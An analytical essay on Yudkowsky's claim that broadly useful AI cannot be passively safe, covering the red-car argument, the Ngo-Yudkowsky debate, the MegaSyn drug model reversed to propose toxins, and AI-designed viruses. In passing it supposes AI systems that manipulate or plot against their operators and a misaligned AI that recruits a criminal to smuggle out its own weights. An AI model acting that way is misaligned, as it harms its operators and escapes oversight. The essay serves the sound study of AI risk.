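# Whether a useful general AI can be passively safe

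## What the argument claims

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their builders intend, have long disagreed about whether an AI could be both broadly useful and harmless by nature. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks nobody is on course to build one. In his view, the general problem-solving skill that makes an AI useful also lets it find and do dangerous things. Such an AI might still run safely, but only while something keeps it in a safe state, as with a nuclear reactor. He also argues that a developer who builds only weak systems does not remove the danger, because somebody else will build a strong one.

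Yudkowsky put the case most sharply in June 2022, in points 4 to 9 of *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The list gives more than forty reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can match people across most intellectual work, will kill everyone. Many of the other points concern the difficulty of giving an AI the right goals. In points 4 to 9, he argues that nobody can avoid that work by building a weaker AI. He calls the list a poorly organised set of rants, and the six points depend on one another, so anyone who wants to test them has to separate them first.

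### The terms

General capability is skill at solving problems that carries over to many kinds of task, including tasks nobody trained the system on. A child who learns to read from picture books, for example, can then read a bus timetable. A pocket calculator lacks this kind of skill, since it beats any human at long division but can do nothing outside arithmetic. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, uses "general-purpose AI" for systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. It also describes their skill as "jagged": systems that answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science still have trouble counting the objects in a picture. Generality therefore comes in degrees, and an AI could be good enough to be dangerous in one field while remaining poor in another.

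A dangerous capability is the ability to cause or enable severe harm, for example by designing a weapon or breaking into computer networks, whether or not anyone uses it. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a locksmith can open most of the front doors on the street, even though the neighbours trust the locksmith not to.

Something is dual-use when it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A match can light a stove or burn down a kitchen. Knowledge can also be dual-use, and the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) gives an example from biology in *Which Future?*. People who design viruses to carry gene therapies want to control how well a virus evades the immune system. Someone who learns to adjust this in one direction can very often adjust it in the other. Nielsen concedes that this is a rule of thumb and does not directly fit nuclear weapons, which depend on a chain reaction rather than on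 adjusting a property up or down.

A system is passively safe if it stays safe with no working safeguard and no human action, because it lacks the power or the tendency to do serious harm. Yudkowsky suggests a sponge to anyone who only needs an object that does nothing dangerous, since "a sponge is very passively safe". A sponge is also useless for anything people want from an AI. Later in the list, he uses the term more precisely, for a level of ability so low that a system poses no threat even if nobody has aligned it. That covers safety through lack of power. Safety through lack of tendency is harder to classify, because a harmless disposition could be part of the system's nature or one more design property that somebody has to maintain.

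Actively maintained safety lasts only while some added mechanism, design property or operator keeps working. A pressure cooker is safe in this way, because the pot can burst if its relief valve clogs. Engineers would classify the cooker differently. In *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991), the International Atomic Energy Agency calls a component "passive" if it needs no outside input to operate. That would include a spring-loaded valve, even though such a valve can fail. The agency reserves "inherent" for cases where the hazard is absent. For example, a plant that contains nothing combustible is inherently safe from fire. The sponge is safe in this stronger sense.

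AI developers make nearly the same distinction under other names. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind might argue that people cannot misuse a model to cause severe harm. If tests show that the model lacks the necessary skill, the developer can argue from inability and needs no mitigations. If the model has the skill, the developer must argue that its mitigations are strong enough, and must have testers attack them. Several companies seem to have moved from the first case to the second in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies released new models with additional safeguards because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker than finding it, but it meant that the companies could no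 longer argue from inability.

### Three claims

With the terms in hand, points 4 to 9 come apart into three claims.

- Inseparability: nobody can build an AI that has useful general skill and lacks dangerous skill. This is point 8, where Yudkowsky argues from the impossibility of a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones.
- Upkeep: an AI with dangerous skill is safe only through properties that must be kept working. This is point 9, with its comparison to reactor cores.
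- Rivals: one developer's restraint does not remove the danger, because others will build the stronger system. This is the business of points 4 to 7, which include his notion of a "pivotal act", a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

Each of these claims could be true while the others are false. If inseparability fails and a company builds an excellent drug designer that cannot design a poison, the rivals claim would be unaffected, because another company may not take the same care. If inseparability holds but upkeep fails, there could be an AI that has the skill to do enormous harm but is built so that it never tends towards doing any, even without ongoing safeguards. If only the rivals claim fails, AI would be a hazardous industry with a few operators who can agree on rules. That would be a serious problem, though governments have handled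 hazardous industries before.

Yudkowsky uses the claims as alternatives. People often ask him why we don't use AI only for some modest task that seems safe, and he has two replies. The first is that the task requires powerful thinking that is not passively safe. The second, which he says applies more often, is that sticking to the modest task will not prevent Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He chose Facebook because its AI leadership was, in his view, openly dismissive of the subject. A critic who produces an AI that is both safe and useful has answered only the first reply.

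Informed readers accept some of the claims and reject others. In August 2022 eight members of DeepMind's alignment team rated every point on the list and published the results in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*. Point 8, inseparability, was among the points with the most agreement, while points 4, 5, 7 and 9 were among the most controversial. One respondent thought that cooperation between Western AI laboratories was feasible and could be enough to end the period of acute risk, or at least buy time. Another objected that narrow AI might help people cooperate. One member mostly disagreed with point 9 because of the talk of pivotal acts, but agreed that an AGI doing something pivotal is not passively safe.

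Answers from eight people at one company, given before the release of ChatGPT, cannot settle much. The respondents also warned that they had often agreed with a statement while disagreeing about how much it mattered for the risk. Still, their answers show that they disagreed with Yudkowsky less about whether skill spreads than about whether the world needs an AI strong enough for that to be fatal.

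The argument depends heavily on what "useful" means. When Yudkowsky asks whether a safe system would be useful, he generally means useful enough to stop every other AI project on Earth. Inseparability is close to true by definition for an AI that capable, because anything that can shut down the world's AI laboratories against their will can do a great deal of harm. Most people have more modest uses in mind, such as writing software or finding a drug. Whether an AI that is useful in this ordinary sense would also have dangerous skills is an empirical question, and the answer is much less obvious.

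### Three routes to harm

Critics often complain that the argument mixes up different ways things can go wrong. There are at least three, and they differ in who, if anyone, is at fault.

A person may misuse the system. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user intentionally instructing an AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent. For example, a hacker might ask the AI to help attack critical infrastructure.

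The system may also cause harm without being asked to. Shah and colleagues' closest term for this is misalignment, where the AI knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. They use "knowingly" very broadly. It doesn't require malice, and it covers even a bias that the model picked up in training and doesn't try to hide. They set aside plain mistakes, such as when an AI running a power grid overloads a line because it doesn't know the line needs repair. They think ordinary testing handles mistakes fairly well because there is no adversary. Yudkowsky's list is mostly about misalignment.

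The system could also hand over a discovery that is itself dangerous, even if the AI is perfectly obedient and the user perfectly decent. Nielsen considers this the main threat, arguing that "a deep enough understanding of reality is intrinsically dual use", and he treats a rogue AI as a special case of it. His opening example is Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear test of 1954. The designers expected 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium that they had believed inert took part in the reaction. An AI that sped up science many times over would also uncover such dangerous facts sooner, while defences, which often need whole societies to coordinate, would still develop only as fast as institutions can act.

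Nielsen most fears a "recipe for ruin", a technology that is cheap, easy to make and able to end humanity. He finds it very likely that advanced AI would lead to one, though he admits that people's intuitions about this depend heavily on their background. The history he recounts shows that science occasionally produces destructive power nobody expected, but not that any such power is both cheap and able to end humanity. One of his own examples even points the other way, since physicists checked in 1946 whether a thermonuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not.

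Yudkowsky thinks people cannot rely on inspecting an AI's output before they act on it, at least where the stakes are highest. In point 30, he argues that a plan worth getting from an AGI draws on things people do not know, so they cannot work out all its effects in advance. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that field. One of the DeepMind respondents disagreed, arguing that verifying is easier than generating. This is plainly true of a sudoku, which takes an hour to solve and a minute to check, but less plainly true of a new organism, whose effects depend on everything it meets after release.

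The three claims apply unevenly to these routes. Inseparability applies to all of them, since the same skill serves the hacker, the misaligned system and the well-meaning researcher who accidentally discovers something dangerous. Upkeep differs by route. To guard against misuse, developers have to maintain refusals, access limits and security against theft of the model. To guard against misalignment, they have to maintain whatever training has done to the system's goals and keep monitoring the system in case the training failed. Neither kind of upkeep helps much against a dangerous discovery, because the AI did what the user asked and the user meant well. Any protection must then come from outside the AI. Nielsen compares this to fire, which he argues people keep in check mainly by making the world around the match safer, not by restricting what a match can do. As of 2014, the United States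 was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety, including materials, building codes and detection.

The claim about rivals also applies to all three routes. A careful developer can refuse to help hackers, align its own model, and keep a dangerous discovery secret, but each of these efforts achieves little if a competitor releases an equally capable model without the same precautions.

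Keeping the routes apart is useful in practice, partly because a remedy for one may make another worse. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) treat both dangers as catastrophic and argue that reducing misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because an AGI aligned with human goals creates a substantial risk that humans will misuse it. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk, though some approaches in principle would not. The routes can also combine. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI that recruits a criminal to help smuggle out a copy of itself.

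### What Yudkowsky does not claim

Yudkowsky writes before his list begins that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He says that if people had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turned out to work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to the history of neural networks. For decades most of them used a complicated and fragile function, the sigmoid, to pass signals from one layer to the next, until researchers found that a very simple one, the ReLU, worked much better. He claims that the alignment field has not yet found its own simple ideas that work, and that it will have to get things right on the first try that really matters.

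A practical method for building a safe and powerful AI soon enough would therefore count against him, but a proof that such an AI could exist would not refute him.

He also does not ask for perfection. He would accept an AGI that carried out some pivotal feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not say that every AI is dangerous, either. He takes for granted that some levels of ability are passively safe and that developers can learn many things from systems at those levels. Even in point 9, about reactor cores, he supposes that the builders have succeeded and are running an AI that could kill everybody but does not. The upkeep claim is about what that success would consist of.

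The tests of the inseparability claim are the reasoning about red and blue cars, a drug-discovery model that proposed poisons, attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from trained models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a model that learned hacking without being trained specifically for it. The tests of the upkeep claim are nuclear reactors, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the same model with its safeguards on and off), and Scientist AI, a design meant to be safe because it has no goals. The tests of the rivals claim are Anthropic's limited release of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the search for a weak AI that could hold back strong ones.

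## Why learning a useful skill also yields dangerous ones: the red car and the blue car

Point 8 of Yudkowsky's list, which MIRI published on its website, is a single sentence. He writes that the algorithms that work best, and that optimisation finds most easily, "readily generalize to problems we'd rather the AI not solve". His example is a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, which he says nobody can build. There is a whole argument inside that sentence, and it is easier to judge in steps:

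1. Developers make an AI by optimisation. They set tasks, and a computer searches a vast space of possible programs for one that does well on them.
2. When the tasks are varied and hard, the programs that this search finds most easily are general ones, which handle many tasks by the same method.
3. A general method for the tasks people want done also works on tasks they don't want done, and some of those are dangerous.
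4. Therefore, an AI that developers train to be broadly useful will also have dangerous skills, unless somebody takes further steps to prevent it.

The words "varied and hard" are not in point 8, but premise 2 is false without them, as any chess program shows.

Premise 1 describes how developers build nearly all modern AI. The program is a neural network, a large formula with many adjustable numbers, sometimes billions or more, and the usual search method is gradient descent. The computer works out which small change to each number would improve the network's score, makes those changes, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers choose the tasks and the scoring, but not the method the network ends up using, and they often don't know what that method is.

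Multiplication shows why premise 2 is plausible. A program that multiplies three-digit numbers could store all 810,000 answers, or it could store the rules of long multiplication. Storing the answers is easy if the tasks stop at the twelve times table, and most children do that. For 810,000 products the rules are far more compact, since they fit on half a page, and they also work on four-digit numbers that never came up in training. In a debate in September 2021, Yudkowsky made a similar point about difficult problems. Each contains many subproblems, and he expects a search to find one set of overlapping methods that handles them all before it finds a separate trick for each.

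Premise 3 needs little defence in this case, since long multiplication works as well on a fraudulent invoice as on an honest one.

Yudkowsky also draws on human evolution. People can design cars even though their brains have regions for sight and movement but none for car design. Natural selection favoured ancestors who chipped better handaxes and outwitted their neighbours, and people with much the same brains later built nuclear power plants. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to need separate training for each field. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, then picked up many skills by training only to predict text. Yudkowsky said that it generalised more, and with a simpler design, than even he had argued for.

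Like the rest of the list, the argument is about what a search finds most easily, and it doesn't rule out what could exist. Georges Perec wrote a whole novel without the letter e, but a writer who wasn't trying to avoid the letter would use it. Similarly, Yudkowsky granted in 2021 that somebody could in principle build a red-car driver that is totally incapable of driving blue cars, but he thought the first red-car driver that gradient descent finds would probably drive blue ones too.

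### The car example, worked through

A driving policy is a rule that turns camera images into steering, throttle and brake commands. Let s be everything about the road and the traffic, and let c be the colour of the car. Colour doesn't change how a car handles, so a good policy f can depend on s alone.

A red-only driver, g, is f with a colour check in front of it:

- if c is red, g(s, c) = f(s);
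- if c is blue, g(s, c) = stay parked.

The obvious way to write g is to write f and add the check, which makes g longer than f. No other way of writing g could make it much shorter than f, because setting c to red in g gives f.

Suppose a developer trains the system only on red cars. In every training example c is red, so f and g behave identically and get the same score. If gradient descent favours simpler solutions at all, as many researchers think it does, it favours f. To get g, the developer has to add blue cars to the training and reward the system for staying parked in them.

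Even then, the system retains the skill of driving blue cars. Since g(s, red) = f(s) on every road, anyone who can make the system register red has the complete driver. They could repaint the car or put a red filter over the camera. They could also delete the check.

This doesn't depend on how the driver works inside. Let h be any policy that drives red cars well on every road, and define a policy w by w(s, c) = h(s, red). Then w drives blue cars just as well as h drives red ones. In this example, at least, anyone who has a policy that drives red cars well can get one that drives blue cars well by fixing the color input to red.

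That proof works only because colour makes no difference to driving. It fails for a forty-tonne lorry, because telling the system that the lorry is a red hatchback will not shorten the braking distance. So the example settles very little about medicine and poison, or about defending and attacking a computer network. For each such pair, somebody has to find out whether the difference between the tasks changes the skill needed, as a vehicle's weight does.

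Real training is also messier than the formal version. A network trained only on red cars might have learned to locate its own bonnet by looking for red, and would then drive a blue car badly. But it would still have learned about roads, junctions and braking, so a little practice in blue cars would probably fix the problem. Yudkowsky's 2021 wording covers this case better than point 8 does. He said it is very hard to build a system that drives red cars but is not "adjacent" to one that, with a few alterations, would be very good at driving blue ones.

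### Absent skills and locked skills

A skill is locked if the system has it but something stops the system from using it, as the colour check does in g. A skill is absent if the system does not have it, so removing a check would not produce it. Driving, for example, is absent in a pocket calculator.

The practical test is how much work it takes to restore the skill. Deleting a colour check takes minutes. Getting a calculator to drive means building a driver from scratch and attaching the calculator to it. The network that gets lost in a blue car needs some retraining, but much less than an untrained network would.

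Testers can't tell g from the calculator by watching the system in normal use, because both leave the blue car parked. They have to try to break the lock, by lying to the system about the colour or by retraining it a little. If they fail, they may just have tried the wrong thing.

Yudkowsky said in 2021 that one could ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars but refuses to. Refusal is a legitimate safeguard, but it has to keep working, so it is a form of actively maintained safety. A system is passively safe through lack of power only if it lacks the skill. Attempts to remove hazardous knowledge from trained models, for example, are much more useful if the knowledge is gone than if it is only hard to reach.

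### From driving to invention

Driving is a modest skill, and Yudkowsky is more concerned with AI that can carry out long technical projects. Such a system has to plan, which in general means searching for the sequence of actions a that maximizes U(M(a)). Here M(a) is the outcome that the system's model of the world predicts for a, and U is a function that scores outcomes.

U plays the role that colour played in the car example, because the search runs the same way whatever U rewards. Suppose a planner can get a vaccine factory built on time by ordering parts early, expecting delays, and finding a second supplier when the first drops out. With a different U, the same planner could get a nerve gas factory built on time. Nate Soares of MIRI, who moderated the 2021 debate, added that some of the danger lies in the plan itself, whoever or whatever wrote it. A plan that succeeds under many conditions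 must contain ways of overcoming obstacles, and one of those obstacles may be a person who wants to stop it.

A planner can only plan with what its world model M covers. If M describes only the wires and transistors on a chip, no choice of U will produce a plan to rob a bank. The argument therefore also depends on the assumption that useful invention requires a broad M, one that covers materials, living things and people. That seems right for an AI that runs a research programme over several years, managing staff and suppliers, but doubtful for an AI that designs better wing shapes.

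Rob Bensinger of MIRI tried to fill this gap in 2023, in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*. The philosopher David Chalmers had asked for a version of the case with explicit premises and a conclusion. Bensinger gives five premises, though he says the real case is an accumulation of evidence rather than a neat deduction. His subject is "STEM-level AGI", an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at roughly human level. The first three premises are that such an AI will by default not value human survival, will by default want everyone dead if it can manage it, and will soon be powerful enough to succeed. The last two are that ruin is then very likely without a breakthrough in alignment or global coordination, and that no such breakthrough is likely to come first.

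Point 8 is a small part of Bensinger's argument. He cites it as one of several reasons that developers would struggle to remove dangerous strategies from an AI strong enough to perform a pivotal act. He would still have other reasons if point 8 were false, such as MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for an agent that lets people shut it down. His conclusion also needs much more support than point 8 can give, because it is about what an AI would do, and point 8 is only about what an AI could do.

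Bensinger links the useful skill to the dangerous ones through what research demands. Most of the thoughts a scientist could have are useless, so a good scientist has to aim nearly all of their thinking at the few questions that matter. He argues that if an AI must be strategic about events inside its own "brain", it will be much harder to keep it from being strategic about events outside it. An AI has "goals" in his sense if it chooses outputs that steer towards some result. It doesn't need consciousness, a picture of itself, or one stable aim, and its only output could be text. A digger wasp doesn't have goals in this sense, because it runs through a fixed routine whatever the result will be.

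The move from steering thoughts to steering the world is the weakest step in Bensinger's argument. A chess engine directs its search very efficiently, but it steers only a game of chess. Bensinger could fairly answer that a chess engine models only the board, whereas a scientist needs a model of the wider world. But then much of his argument depends on the breadth of the world model, and his point about focused thinking adds less than it first appears to.

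### Ngo and Yudkowsky on safe science

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky in the 2021 debate that people would find it very hard to align arbitrarily capable AIs. He was more hopeful because he thought AIs might do most of that work themselves before they became dangerous. He could imagine an AI that understood the world much better than people do but was much less inclined to act on it. He said humans evolved while constantly trying to survive, in groups that rewarded the pursuit of power. Developers don't have to train an AI that way. An AI trained on scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days might excel at them but lose track of what it was doing when left running for a month, because it had never been rewarded for remembering a task for that long.

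Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what a task requires tend to imagine that skills are more separate than they are. He said that if Ngo knew how humans reuse their reasoning about handaxes and other people to prove theorems, he would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems could carry over to reasoning about handaxes and people. Ngo said that ignorance can also cause the opposite error, because people who don't know how several abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

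That exchange seems to me to be close to a draw, and it means that neither man could win by appealing to ignorance.

Yudkowsky worried about some kinds of intellectual work more than others. He thought an AI might prove theorems far beyond human ability without having goals in the world, though he wasn't sure. An AI that only analysed data other people had collected would be more dangerous than a theorem prover, but perhaps less dangerous than an AI doing active science. Active science worried him more because people have to be able to read and judge the results, the AI has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it has to design experiments, which means searching for actions that have particular consequences.

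Ngo also proposed an AI that writes plans for hypothetical situations and never carries them out. Yudkowsky accepted that this would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build it, but said that it would still be dangerous. Someone could describe the actual world to the planner as a hypothetical, and it would produce plans for the actual world without any internal change, just as repainting a car leaves its engine the same. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such a planner lacks the skill to do harm, but a weaker one to someone who only wants a planner that doesn't act unprompted, since a person still has to supply the real situation and carry out the plan.

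Ngo then asked whether training could get an AI to spend 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that an AI able to design nanotechnology would be lethal if it spent even 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. That may be true, but it assumes an AI far more capable than any human engineer. Ngo was mostly thinking of systems only a little above human level, which might not be able to devise a workable plot with 1% of their effort.

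He set out his own position later that month, in a document published with other people's comments as *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty* (2021). He argues that chimpanzee and human brains are very similar, and that the two lines separated too recently for a major change in the underlying method of thinking. He attributes most of the gap in achievement to culture, which lets each generation of humans start from what the last one learned. If he is right, the human case is much weaker evidence for a core of general intelligence that can easily be applied to any task. Beth Barnes, another AI researcher, commented that predicting the world and influencing it might have more in common than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. If so, skill at predicting the world could carry over to influencing it, even if Ngo is right about chimpanzees.

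Yudkowsky answered that he has a more detailed picture of what general intelligence requires, but that the world would not benefit from his winning the debate by listing what current AI lacks. If he is right about the danger, keeping quiet is sensible, because a correct list would help people build what he fears. But readers can't check this part of his support for premise 2, so it deserves less weight than the part they can see.

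### Objections

Superhuman narrow systems are direct evidence against premise 2. Ngo opens his document with them, writing that people once thought of chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, but the algorithm that beat them at it is essentially useless for real-world tasks. He says much the same of the programs that mastered Go and StarCraft, and of those that predict how proteins fold. Yudkowsky readily agreed that AI can outperform people at many tasks without being general enough to try to take over the world.

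His reply is in point 11 of MIRI's list. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and a lost game costs almost nothing. A million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive, so an AI that succeeds at it has to use skills it learned elsewhere. This argument supports premise 2, but only for tasks where so much practice is impractical. Where practice or data is plentiful and success is easy to score, the easiest solution to find may well be narrow, and some of that work is very valuable. But a narrow system can still be dangerous. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can do so for a toxin as well as for a medicine, so premise 3 can still hold within a single field.

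Human experts pose a different problem, this one for premise 3. Many people are brilliant in one field and helpless in others. Paul Erdős, one of the most productive mathematicians in history, left much of the management of his money to a colleague. If general intelligence spread as freely as premise 3 suggests, people who excel in one field should be at least competent in others.

However, the chemist mostly lacks practice. Bensinger says the same could be true of AI, which might be poor at physics for the reasons that many clever people are, such as never having studied it. Yudkowsky's own example was John von Neumann, who had opinions about politics as well as achievements in mathematics and science. One man is weak evidence, and Erdős is a fair counterexample. But the chemist could learn burglary much faster than a chess engine could, and this part of premise 3 still holds. An AI with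 general ability could learn a dangerous skill with some further study. Whether it already has the skill depends on what it has learned, which gives developers a reason to care about what goes into its training.

AI skill is also "jagged" in ways human skill is not, so a model might be excellent at chemistry but, by luck, hopeless at a step needed to make a weapon. This counts against premise 2 as well as premise 3, since uneven skill suggests that training often finds a patchwork of methods rather than one general method. Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as such a patchwork, a mass of shallow, memorised patterns unlike real general intelligence. Ngo thought there was a continuous range between memorised patterns and general intelligence, because a system that has to memorise more and more patterns must start to understand them.

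On either view, unevenness helps less than it might, because developers can't choose which skills a model lacks. A gap in one model may disappear in the next after unrelated training. The conclusion is therefore probabilistic, since a particular model may well lack a particular dangerous skill, and careful tests may give good reason to think so. But there is little reason to expect the gap to last as models improve.

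The strongest objection is that even if the premises are true, the conclusion may apply less often than Yudkowsky thinks, because most useful work may need far less generality than he assumes. Ngo pointed out that people can fill in the gaps for a less general AI, so the two can achieve a great deal together. He also expected AI to surpass humans at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research while it was still a long way from general intelligence. Yudkowsky commented that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, before the world ends, but not with one that designs nanomachinery. When Ngo suggested AIs that only answer questions, Yudkowsky asked which restricted set of questions would be enough to save the world without producing dangerous general machinery inside the AI.

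That is a fair question to ask someone who needs an AI to save the world, but it doesn't rebut someone who needs one to read X-rays. For ordinary purposes, the conclusion applies only to the systems that companies want to build, where it is still fairly strong. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that profitable tasks looked much more problematic to him than theorem-proving. A hospital can buy a program that only reads scans, but a company that hopes to sell one model to hospitals, law firms and software developers has a strong reason to train a general one.

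## A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

Whether skill at finding medicines is also skill at finding poisons depends on chemistry, so the car example cannot settle it. The best-known evidence comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how somebody might misuse AI built for drug discovery. "The thought had never previously struck us," the company's scientists wrote, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They decided to try misusing their own software. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues published the outcome in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022 as *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered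 drug discovery*.

### Reversing the score

The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes molecules and scores them. Neural networks estimate how strongly each molecule would act on a chosen protein in the body, and how toxic it would be. In simplified form,

score = predicted benefit − predicted toxicity.

The program favours proposals that score well, so the search drifts towards molecules that should help patients without poisoning them. This doesn't require any understanding of what medicines are for, just as a child playing "hot and cold" can find a hidden key without knowing what it opens.

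For the conference, the researchers made the program reward toxicity instead of penalising it, which meant changing the minus to a plus in the simplified formula. They ran it overnight on a 2015 Mac, and in less than six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Some were known chemical weapons, though nobody had entered the exact structure of the nerve agent that guided the search. Many others were new, and the program predicted that they would be even more toxic than that agent. The known weapons on the list are some evidence that the predictions track real toxicity, but the evidence is weaker because the researchers had aimed the search at similar substances.

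Urbina found it surreal that the work felt so ordinary. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," he told Scientific American. The company had already used MegaSyn to look for drugs that act on the same protein as the nerve agent, because such drugs can help people with Alzheimer's disease.

MegaSyn was dangerous because of its toxicity estimate, which the company used to protect patients. Any ranking of molecules by toxicity identifies the most toxic as well as the safest. Deleting the estimate would leave a generator that can't tell its medicines from its poisons. The red-only car is different, because deleting its colour check releases its full skill.

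A company could reduce this risk by making the program's toxicity estimate cruder. If the program only passed or failed each molecule, someone who reversed it to look for poisons would get a long list of failures, many of which might cause nothing worse than nausea. But the program would also be less useful for drug discovery, because nearly every medicine is toxic at some dose and chemists have to compare degrees of harm to choose between candidates.

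MegaSyn is also a narrow program, yet it was still dual-use, so a developer doesn't avoid the problem just by staying within one field. The case supports the step in Yudkowsky's argument that says a method for the tasks people want also works on tasks they don't want. It isn't evidence for or against his claim that varied and difficult training tends to produce general methods.

### Between the list and a weapon

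King's College London describes all 40,000 molecules as highly toxic, but for the new ones that was only the program's estimate. The researchers made none of the molecules. They felt uneasy enough to stop before even narrowing the list by computer, and Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist who was not involved in the study, thought they were exactly right. Because they stopped there, nobody knows how many of the candidates are poisonous to people or how many a chemist could make.

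Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly shown that what seems possible in theory may not be possible in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up the creation of lethal weapons. Both could be right, because how much faster generation helps a programme depends on which step is slow. A programme held up by manufacturing would gain little from having more candidates.

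Urbina and colleagues feared that manufacturing was too weak an obstacle, since many companies make chemicals to order and face "few if any checks". They suggested vetting users, running models behind an interface that the owner can restrict, and setting up a hotline for reporting suspicious work. These are all active safety measures, which people have to maintain. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thought such regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology readily leads to weapons.

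The people who ran the experiment were also experts with decades of experience, and they used their own software. A novice in 2022 would probably have struggled to do the same. Expertise may matter less now, at least in the neighbouring field of protein design. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a test of how well language models operate protein-design tools, suggests that leading models can make such design easier by finding information, picking suitable tools and running them. These are all computer tasks, so the laboratory work would still have to be done.

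MegaSyn proposed no poisons until a person changed its aim. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI can escape human control only if it has sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. MegaSyn has no propensity to do anything except raise its score, and it has no way to act on the result. If somebody reversed the score by mistake, they would get a list of poisons and have good reason to delete it. The experiment is therefore good evidence for inseparability in cases of misuse, but it leaves open whether a more capable system would start doing harm unasked.

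### Designs that worked

Since 2022, AI design tools in biology have gone from proposals to working results. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute in California used models called Evo, which are trained on DNA sequences much as a language model is trained on text, to write complete genomes for viruses that infect only the bacterium *E. coli*. The team posted its results in September 2025, and Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* covered them before peer review. *Science* published the reviewed version in August 2026, according to The Decoder's *Stanford and Arc Institute scientists used AI to design new viruses*.

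Evo generated about 700,000 genomes. The researchers chose 285 to build and test, and 16 of those produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than the natural virus used as the template. A mixture of the new viruses overcame resistance in three strains of *E. coli*, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Creates 16 Brand-New Viral Genomes Never Seen in Nature*. This could eventually help doctors treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

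This result supports only limited conclusions. Gulf News' *Scientists use AI to design living viruses for the first time* reports that Oliver Crook, a protein chemist at Oxford who wasn't involved, pointed out that the new viruses are still close relatives of the natural one. The team had also deliberately excluded viruses that infect humans, animals, plants or fungi from the specialised training. Nobody has shown that these models can design a human pathogen, and no patient has received one of the viruses. Success with viral genomes also doesn't show whether the toxic molecules of 2022 would work. But people can no longer dismiss AI designs in general on the ground that they are never made.

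Such tools are also spreading. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools across 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. The count measures availability, and most of the tools may be harmless.

### Bostrom's urn

MegaSyn fits Michael Nielsen's rule of thumb that people who learn to adjust something in one direction can often adjust it in the other. He thinks the pattern extends far beyond biology and chemistry. Quantum mechanics, for example, helped lead to semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but it also underpinned nuclear weapons. Nielsen finds it hard to see how humanity could have had the benefits without the weapons, because both depend on the same understanding of matter.

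The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the hypothesis behind Nielsen's larger worry. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that draws it. His hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". The condition has three parts:

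- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- no reliable mechanism solves global problems that require countries to cooperate;
- people have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in 2023 dollars, but *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) shows that the energy in a large explosion is cheap. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is almost 4 million joules, so the explosion releases about as much energy as a million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about $50,000 at 5 cents each. People are protected because the necessary materials are hard to make and governments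 control them.

Nielsen argues that catastrophes that require few resources may be possible even though none has happened by chance. Molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of random events have tried only a tiny fraction of them, whereas someone who understands the molecules can search where the dangerous arrangements are likely to be. MegaSyn's score directed a search in this way.

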